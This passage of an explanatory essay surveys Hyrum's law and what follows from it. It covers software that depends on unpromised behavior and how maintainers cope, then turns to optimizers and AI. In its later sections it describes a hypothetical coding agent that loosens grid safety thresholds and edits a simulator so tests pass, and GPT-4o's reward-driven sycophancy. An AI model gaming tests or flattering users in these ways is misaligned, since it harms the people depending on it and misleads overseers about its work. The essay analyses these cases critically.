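About 11% of the open-source projects relied on at least one of the 31 unpromised behaviors. At that rate, there would be a 99% chance that at least one of 40 independent projects relied on one of them. But the evidence is much weaker for Hyrum's law itself, which is that every behavior has somebody relying on it.

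Gyori and colleagues later released a public version of NonDex that covers 41 methods and adds a way to find the cause of a failure. The tool turns off shuffling for half of the calls, reruns the test to see which half matters, and repeats this until one call remains. This takes only about 14 rounds even for the failure with the most shuffled calls, 9,710. The search narrowed 74 of 75 failures to a single call. In 41 of these, the call was to getDeclaredFields, which lists the variables defined in a class. In 32 it was a call that iterated through a HashMap, and in one it was to a method that lists the errors another method may raise. The other methods caused no failures.

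Project developers accepted 12 of the 13 fixes the researchers offered, which suggests that few of them had meant to rely on the old results. The first version of NonDex also depended on unpromised behavior. It used private details of Java's code that changed between versions, so it often failed with any Java version other than the exact one the researchers had built it for.

These results could be too low or too high. NonDex misses any reliance that a project's tests don't exercise, and it varies only order and the length of some lists, not speed or the wording of messages. It can also overstate the danger, because a test that checks for a certain order can fail even when the program doesn't depend on that order and users would never have noticed the change.

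The later checker in *Verifying Determinism in Sequential Programs* doesn't need tests. It examines Java source code without running it and either confirms that a program will always give the same output or warns that it may not. In 90,097 lines of code it found 87 previously unknown errors, about one per thousand lines, including some in programs whose developers had worked hard to avoid them. These errors are somewhat different from dependence on unpromised behavior, since output can vary without anybody relying on it. NonDex is still in use. *A Dataset of Reproducible Flaky-Test Failures* (Rafi, Sumon and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,115 tests that can both pass and fail on the same code, and used NonDex to reproduce the failures of those that depended on an unpromised result.

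### Can any evidence count against the law?

Hyrum's law, read literally, is impossible to refute because it requires "a sufficient number of users" without specifying how many. If a behavior turns out to have no dependents, a defender can reply that the system needs more users. It is also impossible to show that a behavior has no dependents, because so much of the world's code is private.

The law becomes testable once someone specifies the numbers, for example by predicting that for each of the 41 methods, at least one of 300,000 Java projects will fail under NonDex. Existing samples are far too small to test this. If no project in a sample of 200 relies on a behavior, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that p is below about 1.5%. A sample that size could easily miss a p of 1 in 100,000, which would still be enough for at least one of a million independent users to rely on the behavior.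 The methods that caused no failures therefore neither refute nor support the law.

The word "all" in Hyrum's Law goes beyond the evidence, since many functions have no known callers and only a few methods accounted for the failures under NonDex. The number of users does matter, because more people have more chances to rely on something. But the behaviors with known dependents also tend to be easy to see, stay the same for years, and save programmers some work. Hash order has all three features. Many more users would make little difference to a behavior that has none of them.

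The weaker claim is nearly as troublesome for a maintainer as the strong one, because she can't tell which behaviors are the exceptions. Chen and colleagues report that maintainers on Maven Central break popular methods about as often as unpopular ones, possibly because they don't know which methods are popular. A search of public code can find at least some callers of these public methods, but it wouldn't find the programs that rely on the order of a list.

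## Can maintainers stop people from depending on what was never promised?

A maintainer who can't tell which behaviors people depend on can vary a behavior so that nobody comes to rely on it, preserve it permanently, or look for programs that rely on it before she releases a change.

### Varying a behavior on purpose

*Hash ordering and Hyrum's Law* describes a company with thousands of places in its code that depend on Java's hash order, which a new version of Java changes. The company's Java team could report thousands of bugs to the teams responsible, but the next upgrade would bring thousands more. JUnit's developers avoided this by promising to keep the order in which tests ran under Java 6. The company's Java team instead changed its copy of Java so that hash order differs every time a program starts. It still had to report bugs wherever tests failed, but only once, because new code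 that relies on the order now tends to fail while its author is testing it.

The developers of LLVM, a widely used collection of compilers and related tools, have several such methods. People expect a compiler to produce the same output from the same input, but code inside the compiler that relies on hash order can make the output vary. *Fighting Hyrum's Law in LLVM*, a May 2026 post by LLVM developer MaskRay, explains how the developers expose such code.

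LLVM mixes a number called a seed into its hash values. In builds with certain developer checks turned on, the seed is the memory address of one of LLVM's own functions. Operating systems commonly load programs at random addresses to make attacks harder, so the seed and the order of items in the hash tables change each time the program runs. In other builds the seed is a fixed number.

A separate option makes LLVM go through some hash tables backwards. Code that needs apple to come before banana then fails on the first run, whereas a random order would keep the two in their usual order about half the time. But code that works in both directions may still fail in another order. Between January and early May 2026, LLVM's developers merged at least three fixes for problems that this option exposed.

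Sorting can similarly leave some behavior unspecified. If a program sorts people by age and two of them are 40, an unstable sorting function may put either one first. LLVM can shuffle the list before sorting it, so that the two come out in random order. A test that passes only if a particular one comes first then fails half the time, and has a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing ten runs in a row.

Engineers at Google used this method before they replaced std::sort, the standard sorting function in C++. According to *Changing std::sort at Google’s Scale and Beyond* (2022), they ran all the company's tests dozens of times and found a couple of thousand that depended on how sorting and related functions treated equal items. Fixing them took about a year. Many were golden tests, which compare a program's whole output with a saved copy. A failed golden test shows that the output has changed but not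 whether the change matters to anyone, so the engineers found the work almost impossible to automate. In a few places they had to keep the old sorting code while teams moved over. A later presentation, *cppcon sort 2023* (2023), reported that the whole effort took two and a half years, increased production speed by 7–8% and led to fixes for thousands of bugs.

Shuffling takes time, and failures are hard to reproduce when results change from run to run. The option described in LLVM's *Unspecified Behavior Randomization* is therefore off by default, and users who turn it on can fix the seed. Programmers who never turn it on can still come to rely on the usual order.

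Some of Google's hash tables also vary the order of their items in production. *Performance Tip of the Week #93* (Kennelly, 2025) describes an older hash function, GoodFastHash, whose only warning that the algorithm might change was a comment. Programmers relied on its results anyway, and some production systems used them as permanent labels for cached data, which blocked improvements. Its successor takes its seed from a memory address, and Google's engineers have since replaced the entire algorithm without trouble from brittle tests. Google's newer hash table, SwissMap, goes further and gives each table its own order. This makes copying a table slower, because the program has to work out each item's place again instead of copying the memory directly.

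Variation works best from the start. When Google introduced SwissMap, so many tests and production systems relied on the old tables that randomizing them all was infeasible. The engineers converted tables one at a time and kept a list of code still allowed to use the old kind, to stop new code from adopting it. Kennelly also warned against hiding every detail, since some are so unlikely to change that hiding them would be wasted effort.

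Programs can also depend on random behavior. The programs in the Google book that use shuffled hash order as a source of random numbers would break if maintainers made the order predictable again. Other users dislike the randomness. Java's maintainers also randomize the order of some newer collections, and a commenter discussing *Hash ordering and Hyrum's Law* mentioned complaints about tests that fail intermittently.

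Engineers have varied things other than order. When a web browser opens a secure connection using a protocol called TLS, it first lists the options it supports. The server should ignore any option it doesn't recognize, but some servers refused the connection instead. Nobody noticed while browsers sent only familiar options, but connections to these servers failed whenever browser makers tried to add a new one.

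David Benjamin of Google described a remedy called GREASE in RFC 8701 (2020), which the IETF published as an informational document, not a standard. Browsers pick meaningless options at random from a reserved set and add them to the lists of options they send to servers. A server that wrongly rejects unfamiliar options then fails as soon as its developers test it with such a browser. But the reserved values are public, so a careless developer could make a server ignore only those and still reject other new options.

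Google's engineers applied the idea to reliability. Programs use the company's Chubby service to agree on which of them may change shared data. Chubby failed so rarely that teams wrote programs that could not work without it, so its few failures caused outages that the public noticed. If Chubby exceeded its availability target in some quarter, the engineers in charge took it down on purpose. A target of 99.95%, for example, would allow about 65 minutes of downtime in 90 days. Programs that needed more than the promised uptime then failed while they were new and easiest to fix. But users lose some service they could have had, so the method suits a company's internal systems better than, say, a hospital's.

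### Keeping the old behavior

The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, would rather preserve what programs rely on. Linux founder Linus Torvalds (2026) repeated their main rule, "we don't break user space", in the mailing-list discussion *[REGRESSION] rseq*. User space is the programs that run on top of the kernel. The rule doesn't cover interfaces inside the kernel, which developers change freely because they can fix the kernel code that uses them at the same time.

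The discussion concerned TCMalloc, Google's memory-management library. *Restartable sequences, TCMalloc, and Hyrum's Law*, an article from the Linux news site LWN, called the case a clear demonstration of the law. TCMalloc uses a kernel feature called restartable sequences, or rseq, which lets a program work quickly on data belonging to the processor it is running on. If the kernel interrupts a step, the program abandons it and can try again. The program and the kernel share a small area of memory, where the field cpu_id_start holds the processor's number. According to the documentation, programs may read this field but not write to it, and the kernel updates it when the program moves to another processor.

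In practice, the kernel used to rewrite the field nearly every time it returned control to the program, even if the number had not changed. TCMalloc's developers used this behavior by having their code store an address of its own partly on top of the field, with the highest bit set to 1. A processor number never has that bit set, so if the bit is 0, the kernel has overwritten the field and the program must look up the address again.

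The constant rewriting became a problem when the C library glibc began using rseq, because it caused slowdowns of up to 15% in programs that often call the kernel. In version 6.19, the kernel's developers therefore cut the updates back to those the documentation guaranteed, and TCMalloc could no longer detect when its stored address was out of date. Stearn (2026), an engineer at the database company MongoDB, reported that TCMalloc could now hand out the same piece of memory twice, which can corrupt the data stored there. MongoDB had heard from users whose databases crashed, and it changed its latest releases so that they would not start on the new kernel.

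Gleixner (2026), who maintains the rseq code, saw three options. Kernel developers could make a small repair, if that proved sufficient; restore the old behavior, which would make things worse for everyone; or declare that the kernel had behaved as promised and TCMalloc was at fault. He preferred the third option, but Torvalds ruled it out, writing that the only guarantee is "what people actually see and use".

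In May the developers merged a fix that keeps both behaviors. A program that registers the original 32 bytes of shared memory gets the old updates, and one that registers a larger area gets the faster version. Gleixner (2026), in *[patch 00/10] rseq*, describes the drawbacks. Programs that use TCMalloc miss the speed gain and newer rseq features, as do programs that use older versions of glibc, which also register 32 bytes, although their developers had followed the documentation. The kernel's developers now have two modes to maintain. The changes, including tests and documentation, added 521 lines and removed 186.

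Kernel developers have also learned to leave less for programs to rely on. Many calls to the kernel take a number whose individual bits turn options on or off. The kernel used to ignore unused bits, so some programs passed random values, and the developers could not give those bits a meaning later. Torvalds explained that most newer calls check the unused bits and return an error if a program sets one.

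Microsoft can preserve old behavior for individual programs with shims, small pieces of code that intercept a program's calls to Windows and answer them as an older version would have. Windows has a list of programs that need shims, and all others get the new behavior. In an early example of such special treatment, described by Joel Spolsky, the game SimCity kept using memory after giving it back, which happened to work under the older system DOS but crashed under Windows. Microsoft's developers added code that checked whether SimCity was running and let it keep using the memory if it was. But Microsoft's testers can do this only for programs they know about, and a company's private software may need a shim that nobody has written.

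Preservation can also weaken security. Attackers often exploit programs that use memory after giving it back, so a system that allows this to keep a game working may also preserve a vulnerability. Attackers have also installed their own shims to run hostile code whenever a chosen program starts. And a maintainer who promises that nothing will ever change can't make urgent repairs. *Software Engineering at Google* calls such a promise a significant gamble and mentions Heartbleed, a flaw disclosed in 2014 that let attackers read secrets from the memory of web servers.

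### Finding dependents before the release

The developers of the programming language Rust test new versions of their compiler on other people's code. Their tool, Crater, uses both the old and new compilers to build the packages in Rust's public library collection and many projects on GitHub. It can also run the packages' tests. If a package works with the old compiler but fails with the new one, the developers can withdraw the change or help the package's author adapt. Running old and new versions on the same inputs and comparing the results is called differential testing. Crater depends on public code, and it reveals a change in behavior only if a test fails.

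Users' tests often pass when they should fail. *Client–Library Compatibility Testing with API Interaction Snapshots* (Monce, Degueule and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis of 262 Java projects by Hejderup and Gousios, in which the projects' tests detected only 47% of artificial faults in libraries the projects used directly and 35% in libraries they reached through other libraries. Some tests never run the affected code, and others run it but don't check the result that changed. In one case from the 2025 paper, a program opens an issue on GitHub when it hits an error. When the researchers made a library return nothing instead of the error's details, the program's test still passed because it checked only part of the issue's text.

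Their tool, GILESI, runs the same tests and records every call the program makes to the library, including the method, the object, the values passed in and the result. After an upgrade, it runs the tests again and compares the two records instead of relying on what the tests check.

For example, a method in the Java library Commons Text used to return a new list of words, but in version 1.10 it began to return a fixed-size list that was still connected to the library's own data. A test that looks for "apple" and "banana" in the list passes with either version, but a program that tries to add a third word fails with the new one. GILESI's two records would contain different types of list, which would alert the developer.

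The researchers tried GILESI on 27 programs that use one of two Java libraries. They replaced library methods one at a time with code that returned only a default value, such as zero. The programs' own tests caught 141 of the 158 resulting faults (89%), and GILESI caught 151 (96%). The researchers expect a bigger difference with subtler faults, but they have not tested this. All the faults were in methods that the tests reached, and GILESI can't record a call that no test makes. It can also miss a change in what a library writes to a file, and it can raise false alarms. For example, it would report the new type of list in Commons Text even to a developer whose program never adds a word.

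Linux 6.19 also broke a documented rseq guarantee on ARM64 processors. Gleixner said that the kernel's existing tests could have caught this if any automated system had run them before the release.

Many companies release changes in stages. They might start with 1% of users, watch for errors, and continue if they see none. If something goes wrong, they can roll back to the previous version. This works well for common failures but can miss rare ones. Suppose one user in 10,000 depends on the old behavior, and the first stage reaches 1,000 of a million users. The chance that these 1,000 include at least one such user is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10%. The full release would cause failures for about 100 users.

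The provider also has to hear about the failures. Cloudflare released its DNS change gradually, but this gave little protection because the failures occurred on other people's equipment.

A staged release can itself cause failures, because old and new versions run side by side for a while. *Changing std::sort at Google’s Scale and Beyond* gives the hypothetical example of a compression program that sorts data and compares a checksum with one from another server. If only one server has the new sorting code, the checksums may differ, even though they would have matched if both servers had run the same version.

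Rolling back is easiest for a company that runs the software itself. Cloudflare could restore its own servers, but the kernel's developers can't reinstall an old kernel on other people's machines. When Gleixner posted his fix in late April, support for the 6.19 series had already ended. In June, Stearn reported that on version 7.0.10, MongoDB's tests passed on ordinary PC processors but still crashed frequently on ARM64.

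### Version numbers and notice periods

Version numbers let users decide when to accept a change. Deprecating a feature means announcing that it will be removed, usually after a period in which it still works. Both help mainly with changes that the maintainer knows will break something. A maintainer who removes a function can raise the major version number, though many forget to. But if she speeds up a function and thereby changes the order of its results, she may see no reason to warn anyone. A compiler can warn wherever a program calls a deprecated function, but it usually can't detect whether the program relies on the order of a function's results.

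The kernel's repair works somewhat like a version number, since the size of the shared memory determines which behavior a program gets. Old programs keep working without their users doing anything. But the developers have to maintain the old mode as long as anyone needs it, and they may never find out when the last old program is gone.

Deprecation also creates work for users. The Google book says the traditional approach, in which each team replaces a deprecated component itself, scales badly. If 50 teams use the component, all 50 have to learn how to replace it. Google came to require the team making such a change to either update the other teams' code itself or keep the old uses working. That team has to learn the process only once, but it needs permission to edit everyone's code, which maintainers of public libraries don't have.

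### Who is to blame?

Peter Zijlstra, another kernel developer, blamed TCMalloc's developers for the failure. They had relied on something the documentation forbade, other people had told them so years earlier, and a kernel debugging option would have exposed it. Torvalds considered the option irrelevant because ordinary users never turn it on. He checked the kernel in Fedora, a popular version of Linux, and found the option turned off there too. He admired TCMalloc's trick, writing "If it works, it's not stupid," and thought the fault lay entirely with the kernel, whose developers had failed to enforce their own rule.

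Torvalds's demanding standard would also reject LLVM's shuffling as an excuse for breaking programs that rely on the order of equal items, because the shuffling is also off by default. Gleixner replied that the kernel's check added too much overhead to run all the time. Maintainers often can't enforce a rule constantly for this reason, and they may then have to keep the behavior that programs depend on.

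Gleixner's better argument was about the other users of rseq, because he feared that a single abuser could take over a shared interface forever. Weimer (2026), who took part in the same discussion, pointed out that once TCMalloc uses rseq in its own way, no other library in the same program can use it. Gleixner also complained that TCMalloc's developers had not adopted an extension that would have solved the problem. A programmer who accidentally relies on hash order mostly endangers her own program, but TCMalloc's developers knew that they were affecting others, since they noted in a code comment that the trick makes the field unusable for its original purpose.

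Google settles many such disputes internally with a custom known as the Beyoncé rule. If a change to shared code breaks a product and no automated test caught the problem, the product's team is at fault for not having written one. This is reasonable when the maintainers run everyone's tests before making a change, as Google's do, but most users of a public library can't expect its maintainers to run their tests.

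None of this would have helped the people whose databases crashed, who had broken no rule and probably had never heard of rseq. Stearn agreed that TCMalloc's use of the field was questionable but wanted existing programs to keep working. *Hash ordering and Hyrum's Law* similarly argues that people who rely on hash order are wrong, but that even the best engineers make mistakes, and that making the mistake impossible is more useful than blaming them. The kernel's developers eventually did this for rseq. Old programs keep the behavior they relied on, but in the new mode the kernel shuts down any program that it detects writing to the field.

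## What happens when an optimizer treats the contract as the boundary of its task?

Torvalds and Gleixner could weigh TCMalloc's users against everyone else's speed because they knew about both. An optimizer is any process that searches for the option that scores best on an objective, so it considers only what the objective measures. If it may choose anything the contract permits, nothing makes it preserve behavior that the contract leaves out.

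### Searching inside the contract

The optimizer considers every implementation that meets the contract and picks the one that scores highest on some objective, such as speed or low memory use. Some of these implementations also keep every program now in use working. The current implementation is one of them if it meets the contract, so at least one exists. But nothing in the objective favors these implementations, and nobody knows exactly which ones they are.

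Let C be the set of implementations that satisfy the contract, and S the subset of C that breaks no dependent program. Let d be the best score in C minus the best score in S, which can't be negative because S lies inside C. If d is above zero, a perfect search of C always breaks somebody's program. If d is zero, at least one of the top-scoring implementations is safe, and whether the optimizer chooses a safe one depends on how it breaks ties.

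Suppose a sorting routine's contract promises to return the same records in order of a chosen key, in time roughly proportional to n log n for n records. The current version is a merge sort, which keeps records with equal keys in their original order but needs room for a second copy of the list. An optimizer told to minimize memory replaces it with heapsort, which needs only a few extra variables. For a million records of 100 bytes each, this saves about 100 megabytes.

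A help desk uses the routine to sort its tickets by priority, with 1 the most urgent. Ann called first with priority 2, then Bob with priority 2, then Cara with priority 1. The merge sort returns Cara, Ann, Bob. Heapsort moves a record with the largest priority number to the front, swaps it with the last unsorted record, and repeats.

| Step | List |
|---|---|
| Start, with a largest key already in front | Ann 2, Bob 2, Cara 1 |
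| Swap the first record with the last; Ann's place is now final | Cara 1, Bob 2, Ann 2 |
| Bring the largest unsorted key to the front | Bob 2, Cara 1, Ann 2 |
| Swap the first record with the last unsorted one | Cara 1, Bob 2, Ann 2 |

Bob now gets help before Ann, although she called first. Both outputs meet the contract, and a test that checks only for the priorities 1, 2, 2 passes with either one. The help desk's programmer never wrote code to put earlier callers first, because the old routine happened to do that.

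The optimizer might have avoided harming Ann if it had considered more sorting methods. Insertion sort keeps equal records in order and needs almost no extra memory, but it is too slow for the contract. Block merge sort is more complicated, but it keeps the order, meets the time limit and needs only a small fixed amount of memory. If the optimizer considers it and ignores tiny differences in memory, d is zero and block merge sort ties with heapsort. If the optimizer then breaks the tie by choosing the shorter code, it will probably still pick heapsort.

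### When a stronger search does more damage

Suppose 1% of the acceptable implementations drop a behavior that somebody needs, and an optimizer examines some number of implementations at random and picks the one that scores highest. The table shows the chance that its pick drops the behavior. In the second column, implementations that drop the behavior always outscore those that keep it. In the third column, the behavior doesn't affect the score. In the last column, implementations that drop the behavior always score worse.

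| Implementations examined | Dropping it raises the score | No effect on the score | Dropping it lowers the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 1% | practically zero |
| 100 | 63% | 1% | practically zero |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 1% | practically zero |

A stronger search is more dangerous only when preserving the behavior worsens the score, as it did at Cloudflare, where the code that produced the old record order used an extra list. When the behavior doesn't affect the score, the risk depends on how many of the acceptable implementations keep it. For example, a hash table can list five items in 120 orders. If a program relies on one particular order and the optimizer picks an order at random, the program will fail 119 times out of 120, however strong the search is.

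Many optimizers start from working code and make small edits rather than picking a program at random, so most of the code's behavior survives because no edit touched it. A search that moves further from the old code loses some of this protection.

Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that the effect of further optimization depends on how the measure's errors compare with the thing people want, although the law is often taken to mean that more optimization is always worse. If extreme errors are rarer than extremely good results, the top scorers are mostly good and further optimization still helps. As extreme errors become more common, further optimization becomes useless and eventually harmful. For a code optimizer, the error includes the damage to dependents that the score leaves out. A change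 that saves a little memory but cuts off a million computers is an extreme error of this kind.

### Variables that nobody mentioned

The computer scientist Stuart Russell described the general problem. If a system optimizes a function of n variables and the objective depends on only k of them, it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, they may hate the solution. The change isn't always extreme, though. Heapsort merely stopped preserving the order of equal records.

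*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves conditions under which omitting something a person values from an optimizer's objective must lead to a bad outcome. In its model, a person cares about L attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but limited resources force trade-offs between them. A robot receives an objective that includes fewer than L of the attributes, and it keeps changing the world to raise its score.

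Their first theorem is that if the robot settles on a final state, every unmentioned attribute will be at its lowest possible value. If one were above its minimum, the robot could raise its score by lowering that attribute slightly and spending the freed resources on an attribute that counts, so the state would not be final.

One example is a system that recommends posts on a website. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Overall value is the sum of the four. None can fall below zero, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose the site starts with 5 of each, for a total of 20. A system rewarded only for revenue and engagement ends with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, so the total falls to about 14.1.

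The designers in this example lose about 30%, because nothing can fall below zero. The second theorem covers unlimited losses. It requires that for every level of value u, the possible states worth at least u form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is impossible or bad. If this condition holds and an unmentioned attribute can fall far enough, optimizing any fixed incomplete objective eventually takes the person below any given level of value. If the condition fails, the robot can pursue some incomplete objective without this happening.

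How much of this applies to software depends on whether the unpromised behavior uses resources. Speed and memory often trade off, so an optimizer told only to save memory would slow a lookup service down to whatever limit the contract sets. If the contract sets none, nothing in the optimizer's objective prevents further slowing. But a DNS reply takes up the same space whichever record comes first, and the theorems don't cover behaviors that use no extra resources. They also treat attributes as quantities that can fall gradually, whereas a sorting routine either keeps equal records in their original order or doesn't. The harm from Ann's longer wait for help is also limited.

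The theorems also assume that nobody corrects the objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a person who keeps updating it can expect steady improvement if the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with the updates, and if each new objective includes the attributes that matter most at the time. A maintainer who adds a test after each complaint does something similar. But she learns about a dependent only after its program has failed, so a fast optimizer can break many programs before the first complaint arrives.

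*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a hypothetical, highly capable coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its objective rewards fewer outages and passing scores on simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It then edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. The designers could forbid both tricks once they had seen them, but they couldn't list every such trick in advance.

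The paper's main theorem sets D/p as the minimum amount of information about the designers' wishes that a safe objective must contain. Here p is the best chance that a capable agent has, on average, of bringing about any particular outcome, and D measures how far a safe result exceeds what an arbitrary objective would produce. The minimum depends on p because most outcomes on a list of acceptable ones will be unattainable, so the list needs about 1/p entries.

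Marklund and colleagues think this makes a safe objective impractical, because describing a single outcome might take terabytes, but that doesn't follow from the theorem. On their scale, if safety requires a value of 0.5 and an arbitrary objective gives about 0.01, D is 2.3 bits. If p is one in a million, the minimum is 2.3 million bits, which is smaller than many photographs. The minimum becomes prohibitive only if p is far smaller or safe outcomes are extremely rare.

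The theorem also assumes that learning whether one outcome is good reveals nothing about any other. This is usually false in software, since someone who wants equal records kept in order in one list will probably want the same in another. A second version of the theorem lets the agent generalize within groups of similar outcomes, but not between groups.

The same paper supports the advice to make small edits. It proves that, under a mild condition, an objective with even a tiny amount of information about the designers' wishes can be useful if the agent optimizes it weakly enough and stays close to a harmless default. The authors call this Goldilocks' law.

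### When the optimizer is the dependent

An optimizer can also rely on unpromised behavior itself. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes how Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex used artificial evolution to design a circuit on a real chip. The chip was an array of 64 × 64 cells, each of which software could configure to perform a simple logical operation. Thompson used a corner of 100 cells, whose settings took up 1,800 bits. The circuit had to output one voltage for a 1 kHz tone and another for a 10 kHz tone. A clock to time the signal would have made this easy, but he didn't provide one. Each cell reacts in a few billionths of a second, about 100,000 times faster than the tones vary.

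He started with 50 random strings of 1,800 bits, loaded each into the chip and measured the difference between the average voltages for the two tones. Each generation, he kept the best string unchanged and filled the other 49 places with mixed and slightly altered copies of parent strings, favoring better strings as parents. After about 4,100 generations the circuit worked without visible errors, and he let the search run to 5,000.

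Thompson fixed cells at constant values, checked whether the circuit still worked, and found that only 32 of the 100 mattered. Some of the 32 had no connection through which they could affect the output, yet fixing them made the circuit worse. One was essential even though its output was not connected to anything. He suspected that these cells influenced their neighbors through the power supply or electromagnetic effects. The chip's designers had meant each cell to behave as a logic gate, and a human engineer would have relied only on that behavior. The search measured only voltages, so it could use anything that changed them.

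The circuit worked over the 10°C range of temperatures that had occurred during the search. Its output began to flicker when Thompson took the chip outside that range, either by warming it with a 60-watt light bulb or by opening the laboratory windows on a cool evening. When he loaded the best circuit into a different corner of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%, though another circuit in the final population came within 0.1% of perfect there. In this paper, Thompson expected the circuit to fail on every other chip but hadn't tested it on any, although people often retell the story as if he had.

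A single search ran about 250,000 trials, with fifty circuits in each of 5,000 generations, and kept whatever scored well. A system may therefore not need many users before something depends on its quirks. Thompson proposed a remedy much like LLVM's shuffling. He wanted to test each candidate on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and voltages, so that a circuit relying on one chip's peculiarities would score badly.

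### A chat model that passed its checks

Companies train chat models by optimization too. The model writes answers, a set of reward signals rates them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

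OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Suppose an honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on user ratings, and a flattering one scores 6 and 9. The honest answer wins by 7.4 to 6.6 if the main signal counts for 80% of the total, but the flattering one wins by 7.5 to 6.5 if the two signals count equally.

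OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but no release test measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update. By Sunday, April 27, the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

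This case differs from the help desk's because OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, already explicitly discouraged sycophancy. But the reward signals and release tests didn't enforce that part well enough. A written promise doesn't constrain an optimizer unless something measures whether it is kept. The effective boundary of the search was therefore the tests, which some models could pass while violating the Model Spec.

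### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users. Willison (2025), in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, noted that developers could still use GPT-4o through the API, and that losing it without warning could hurt people who relied on it for personal advice. Thousands protested, and within days OpenAI restored the model for paying users.

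*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 English posts with the hashtag #Keep4o from that August. About 13% showed that the writer relied on the model for work, and about 27% expressed an emotional attachment to it. Some users had spent a long time learning the model's quirks and building their working methods around them, and one called its loss "a huge blow to business". The posts came from only 381 accounts, so the percentages are weak evidence about users in general, but the posts show that some people had come to depend on the model's style as well as its answers.

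Users may be wrong about which behavior they miss. Many described GPT-4o's successors as cold, but *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical comparison of several GPT generations, concluded that the difference was not in empathy. A maintainer who asked these users what to preserve might therefore have preserved the wrong behavior.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users on February 13, 2026, and from the last business and education plans after April 3. OpenAI (2026) said in the announcement that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, and that newer models had become warmer and more creative because of the protests. If that share refers to all users, it would be 500,000 people out of 500 million. Later models have drawn the same complaints. Blake (2026), in *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*, reported in November that fans of GPT-5.6 considered its replacement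 inferior.

Some critics think OpenAI should not have preserved the old behavior. One of them, Terre, told VentureBeat that GPT-4o's training had made it prone to flattery and to reinforcing delusions, and that the campaign to save it was evidence of this. Unlike a hash table, a model trained on users' approval may gain dependents by pleasing them. If so, optimization helps create the dependence that later makes the model hard to change. The argument is weaker for people who used GPT-4o for work, whose reasons for wanting it back had little to do with flattery.

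### Does a chat model have a contract?

The sorting routine's contract fits in one sentence, and anyone can check an implementation against it. Nobody wrote a comparable contract for GPT-4o's tone or sense of humor. These came out of training, and OpenAI's staff had to learn about them much as users did, by talking to the model. If the contract covers only the format of requests and replies, then C contains almost every model that can answer a question, and nearly everything people value about GPT-4o falls outside the contract.

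OpenAI makes firmer promises to developers about timing. In its API documentation, it promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model and three months for specialized variants, unless safety or compliance requires less. Developers can also request a dated version of a model, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, instead of the newest one. A dated version preserves behavior without anyone having to describe it, much as GitHub's promise of identical archives did, but only until the version is shut down. The shutdown date for gpt-4o-2024-08-06 is January 14, 2027, three months after the notice. OpenAI advises developers to run typical requests on the old and new models and compare the results. Developers have to do this differential testing themselves because only they know which behaviors they need.

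The Model Spec didn't prevent training from producing a sycophantic model in April 2025, but it gave OpenAI a standard by which sycophancy was a fault rather than a matter of taste. People who missed GPT-4o's style had no such document to point to. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell compare incomplete objectives to the incomplete contracts that economists study, in which the parties can't foresee every circumstance. Custom and the courts can supply some of a contract's missing terms, but in training someone has to build them into the rewards or the tests.

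Some of GPT-4o's users now want a guarantee of permanent access to it. In October 2026, *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续*, an article in the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, reported on a campaigner called BlueBeba, who proposed that OpenAI publish the weights of retired models. Weights are the numbers, produced by training, that determine how a model responds. OpenAI could then stop running GPT-4o, and the people who depend on it could pay to run it themselves. Their copies would keep whatever faults the model has, and OpenAI could no longer correct them.

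## Do AI coding agents preserve behavior that nobody specified?

A coding agent is an AI model that can read and edit a project's files and run commands to complete a task. Like other optimizers, agents can fail to preserve behavior that their instructions and tests don't cover, although making only small edits to a working program limits the damage. The evidence on how well they preserve such behavior is largely indirect, and much of it comes from models that companies have since improved on.

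### Pull requests by agents and by people

A pull request is a proposed change to a project's code, which the project's maintainers can accept or reject. *Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers* (Ferdous, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compared 7,191 pull requests by agents with 1,402 by people, all from Python projects on GitHub. The agents were Claude Code, Copilot, Cursor, Devin and Codex, and the pull requests date from 2025 or earlier. At least Claude Code and Codex now run on newer models.

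The researchers selected five kinds of task and split the pull requests into patches, one per changed file, leaving out tests and examples. Their tool compared the code before and after each patch and looked for 17 patterns that can break other programs, such as a removed function or a changed parameter. The table shows the share of patches with at least one such pattern.

| Task | Agents | People |
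|---|---|---|
| New features | 2.89% | 7.74% |
| Bug fixes | 2.69% | 5.32% |
| Performance improvements | 4.12% | 0.90% |
| Refactoring | 6.72% | 4.36% |
| Chores (routine upkeep) | 9.35% | 4.95% |
| All five | 3.45% | 7.40% |

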